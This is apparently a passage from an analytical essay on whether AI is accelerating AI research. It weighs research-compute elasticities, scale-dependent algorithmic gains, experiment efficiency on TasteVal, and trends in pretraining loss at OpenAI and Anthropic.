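Anthropic's figures are hard to reconcile with the lowest elasticity. If software progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, the speedup already exceeds that elasticity's limit of 2.2, unless Anthropic also increased its research compute faster than usual. If labor is twelve times as productive, as its staff say, and research compute stayed on its usual path, an elasticity between 0.5 and 0.8 fits best. That range would leave some room for further acceleration, but much less than Greenblatt's formula allows.

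METR found no obvious bottleneck, including compute for experiments, that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects labor to replace experiments or expects Anthropic to keep adding chips. Tadepalli favors the second explanation. If labor and compute are hard to substitute for each other, compute also accounts for more of the acceleration so far. AI's share of the combined effect would stay below 75% even if the cost of compute quadrupled with every doubling.

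Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to expect a bottleneck. Some algorithmic improvements are "scale-dependent", meaning they help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Much of the measured progress in software may come from a few such improvements, whose benefits grew as developers bought more chips. Researchers with a fixed number of chips would then progress more slowly than the historical record suggests. Small tests might also miss the most valuable ideas.

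Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees with the direction of this argument but thinks the effect is small. The dispute is about a ratio called *r*:

*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

When AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let those chips do more research, which leads to still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Some algorithmic improvements yield larger gains at larger scale, so growing training runs inflate the measured gains and make *r* look too high.

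Davidson illustrates the correction with invented numbers. A company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the better model with the old algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But this compares them at the larger scale of 2026. If the company instead trains a model with the new algorithms on 10²⁵ FLOP and finds that the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the new algorithms are only 2.5 times as efficient.

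Davidson thinks that in practice companies measure their progress every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. This is plausible, but a small correction could still change the conclusion. In the invented example, *r* falls by about a quarter, which would turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9. Epoch AI also warns that some estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions. With errors that large, nobody can say with confidence whether the true value is above or below 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to settle this.

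### More progress from each chip

A chip count becomes a worse guide to research if developers learn to get more from each chip. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers use a lot of compute to find algorithms that let them train a better model with less compute.

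Better algorithms also reduce the compute a developer needs to match its earlier results. In a comment on a post by backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that improvements available in 2026 made pretraining about three times as efficient. By that estimate, if Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the company could now train an equally good model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov inferred this partly from the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is only a rough outside estimate.

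AI may also be making experiments more efficient. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test mostly measured the model's choice of experiments rather than its coding. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

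If the same gain applied to a developer's whole research program, 900,000 H100e would be as useful as about 2.1 million, and Greenblatt's formula would predict research 1.45 times as fast. The real gain is probably smaller for now, because a developer's own researchers may choose experiments better than recruited experts do, and a large training run leaves less room to try alternatives than a small task does. But the trend matters more than the current level, because efficiency that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, far faster than any developer's fleet grows.

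Pretraining loss provides another kind of evidence. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates from these data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

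More compute alone can't explain a trend seven times as fast as the old one. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by a little less than the one before, so progress should slow if compute grows steadily. If tenfold growth a year had produced the old trend, the new one would need growth of at least ten-million-fold a year. Better algorithms or data must therefore account for most of the improvement.

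It is less clear how much the result reveals about research in general. Training a model on more code like OpenAI's would lower its loss on this test without improving it equally at everything else. The comparison also depends on the earlier period, when OpenAI didn't always make its training runs larger. And loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast a model's strength, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development.

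### From a chip count to a pace

Estimates of research compute give a fairly firm upper limit on how much experimentation a developer can do. At 40% of their peak speed, OpenAI's roughly 900,000 research H100e could do about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 30 days, enough for 18 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or 1,800 runs a hundredth of that size. More labor can't raise this total, although it can improve the choice of experiments. An outsider can therefore reject a claim that OpenAI tried thousands of ideas at full scale in a month, but not a claim that it made a major discovery with a few small runs.

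Turning compute into a pace of research is much less reliable, mainly because of uncertainty about labor. In Greenblatt's formula, if AI has made researchers somewhere between 2 and 12 times as productive, the same compute supports a pace 1.5 to 3.9 times as fast as before. Errors in the chip count matter far less, since an estimate of research compute that is 50% too high makes the predicted pace only 20% too high.

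Trends in research compute over a year or more are still informative. A developer whose research compute grows steadily can keep making progress even as ideas become harder to find. If that growth stopped, progress would probably slow unless labor or the efficiency of experiments increased fast enough to compensate. Permits and chip orders can reveal a halt in compute growth well in advance.

Sudden accelerations are much harder to see from outside. OpenAI's plan to triple its compute spending in 2026 was in line with its usual growth, so outsiders couldn't infer from it that the company's loss would start falling seven times faster. At Anthropic, an important part of the evidence was scores for unreleased models, which outsiders don't have.

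Totals for the whole industry can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total accelerated mainly because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Growth in total compute can speed up for the same reason, even if no developer's own growth does.
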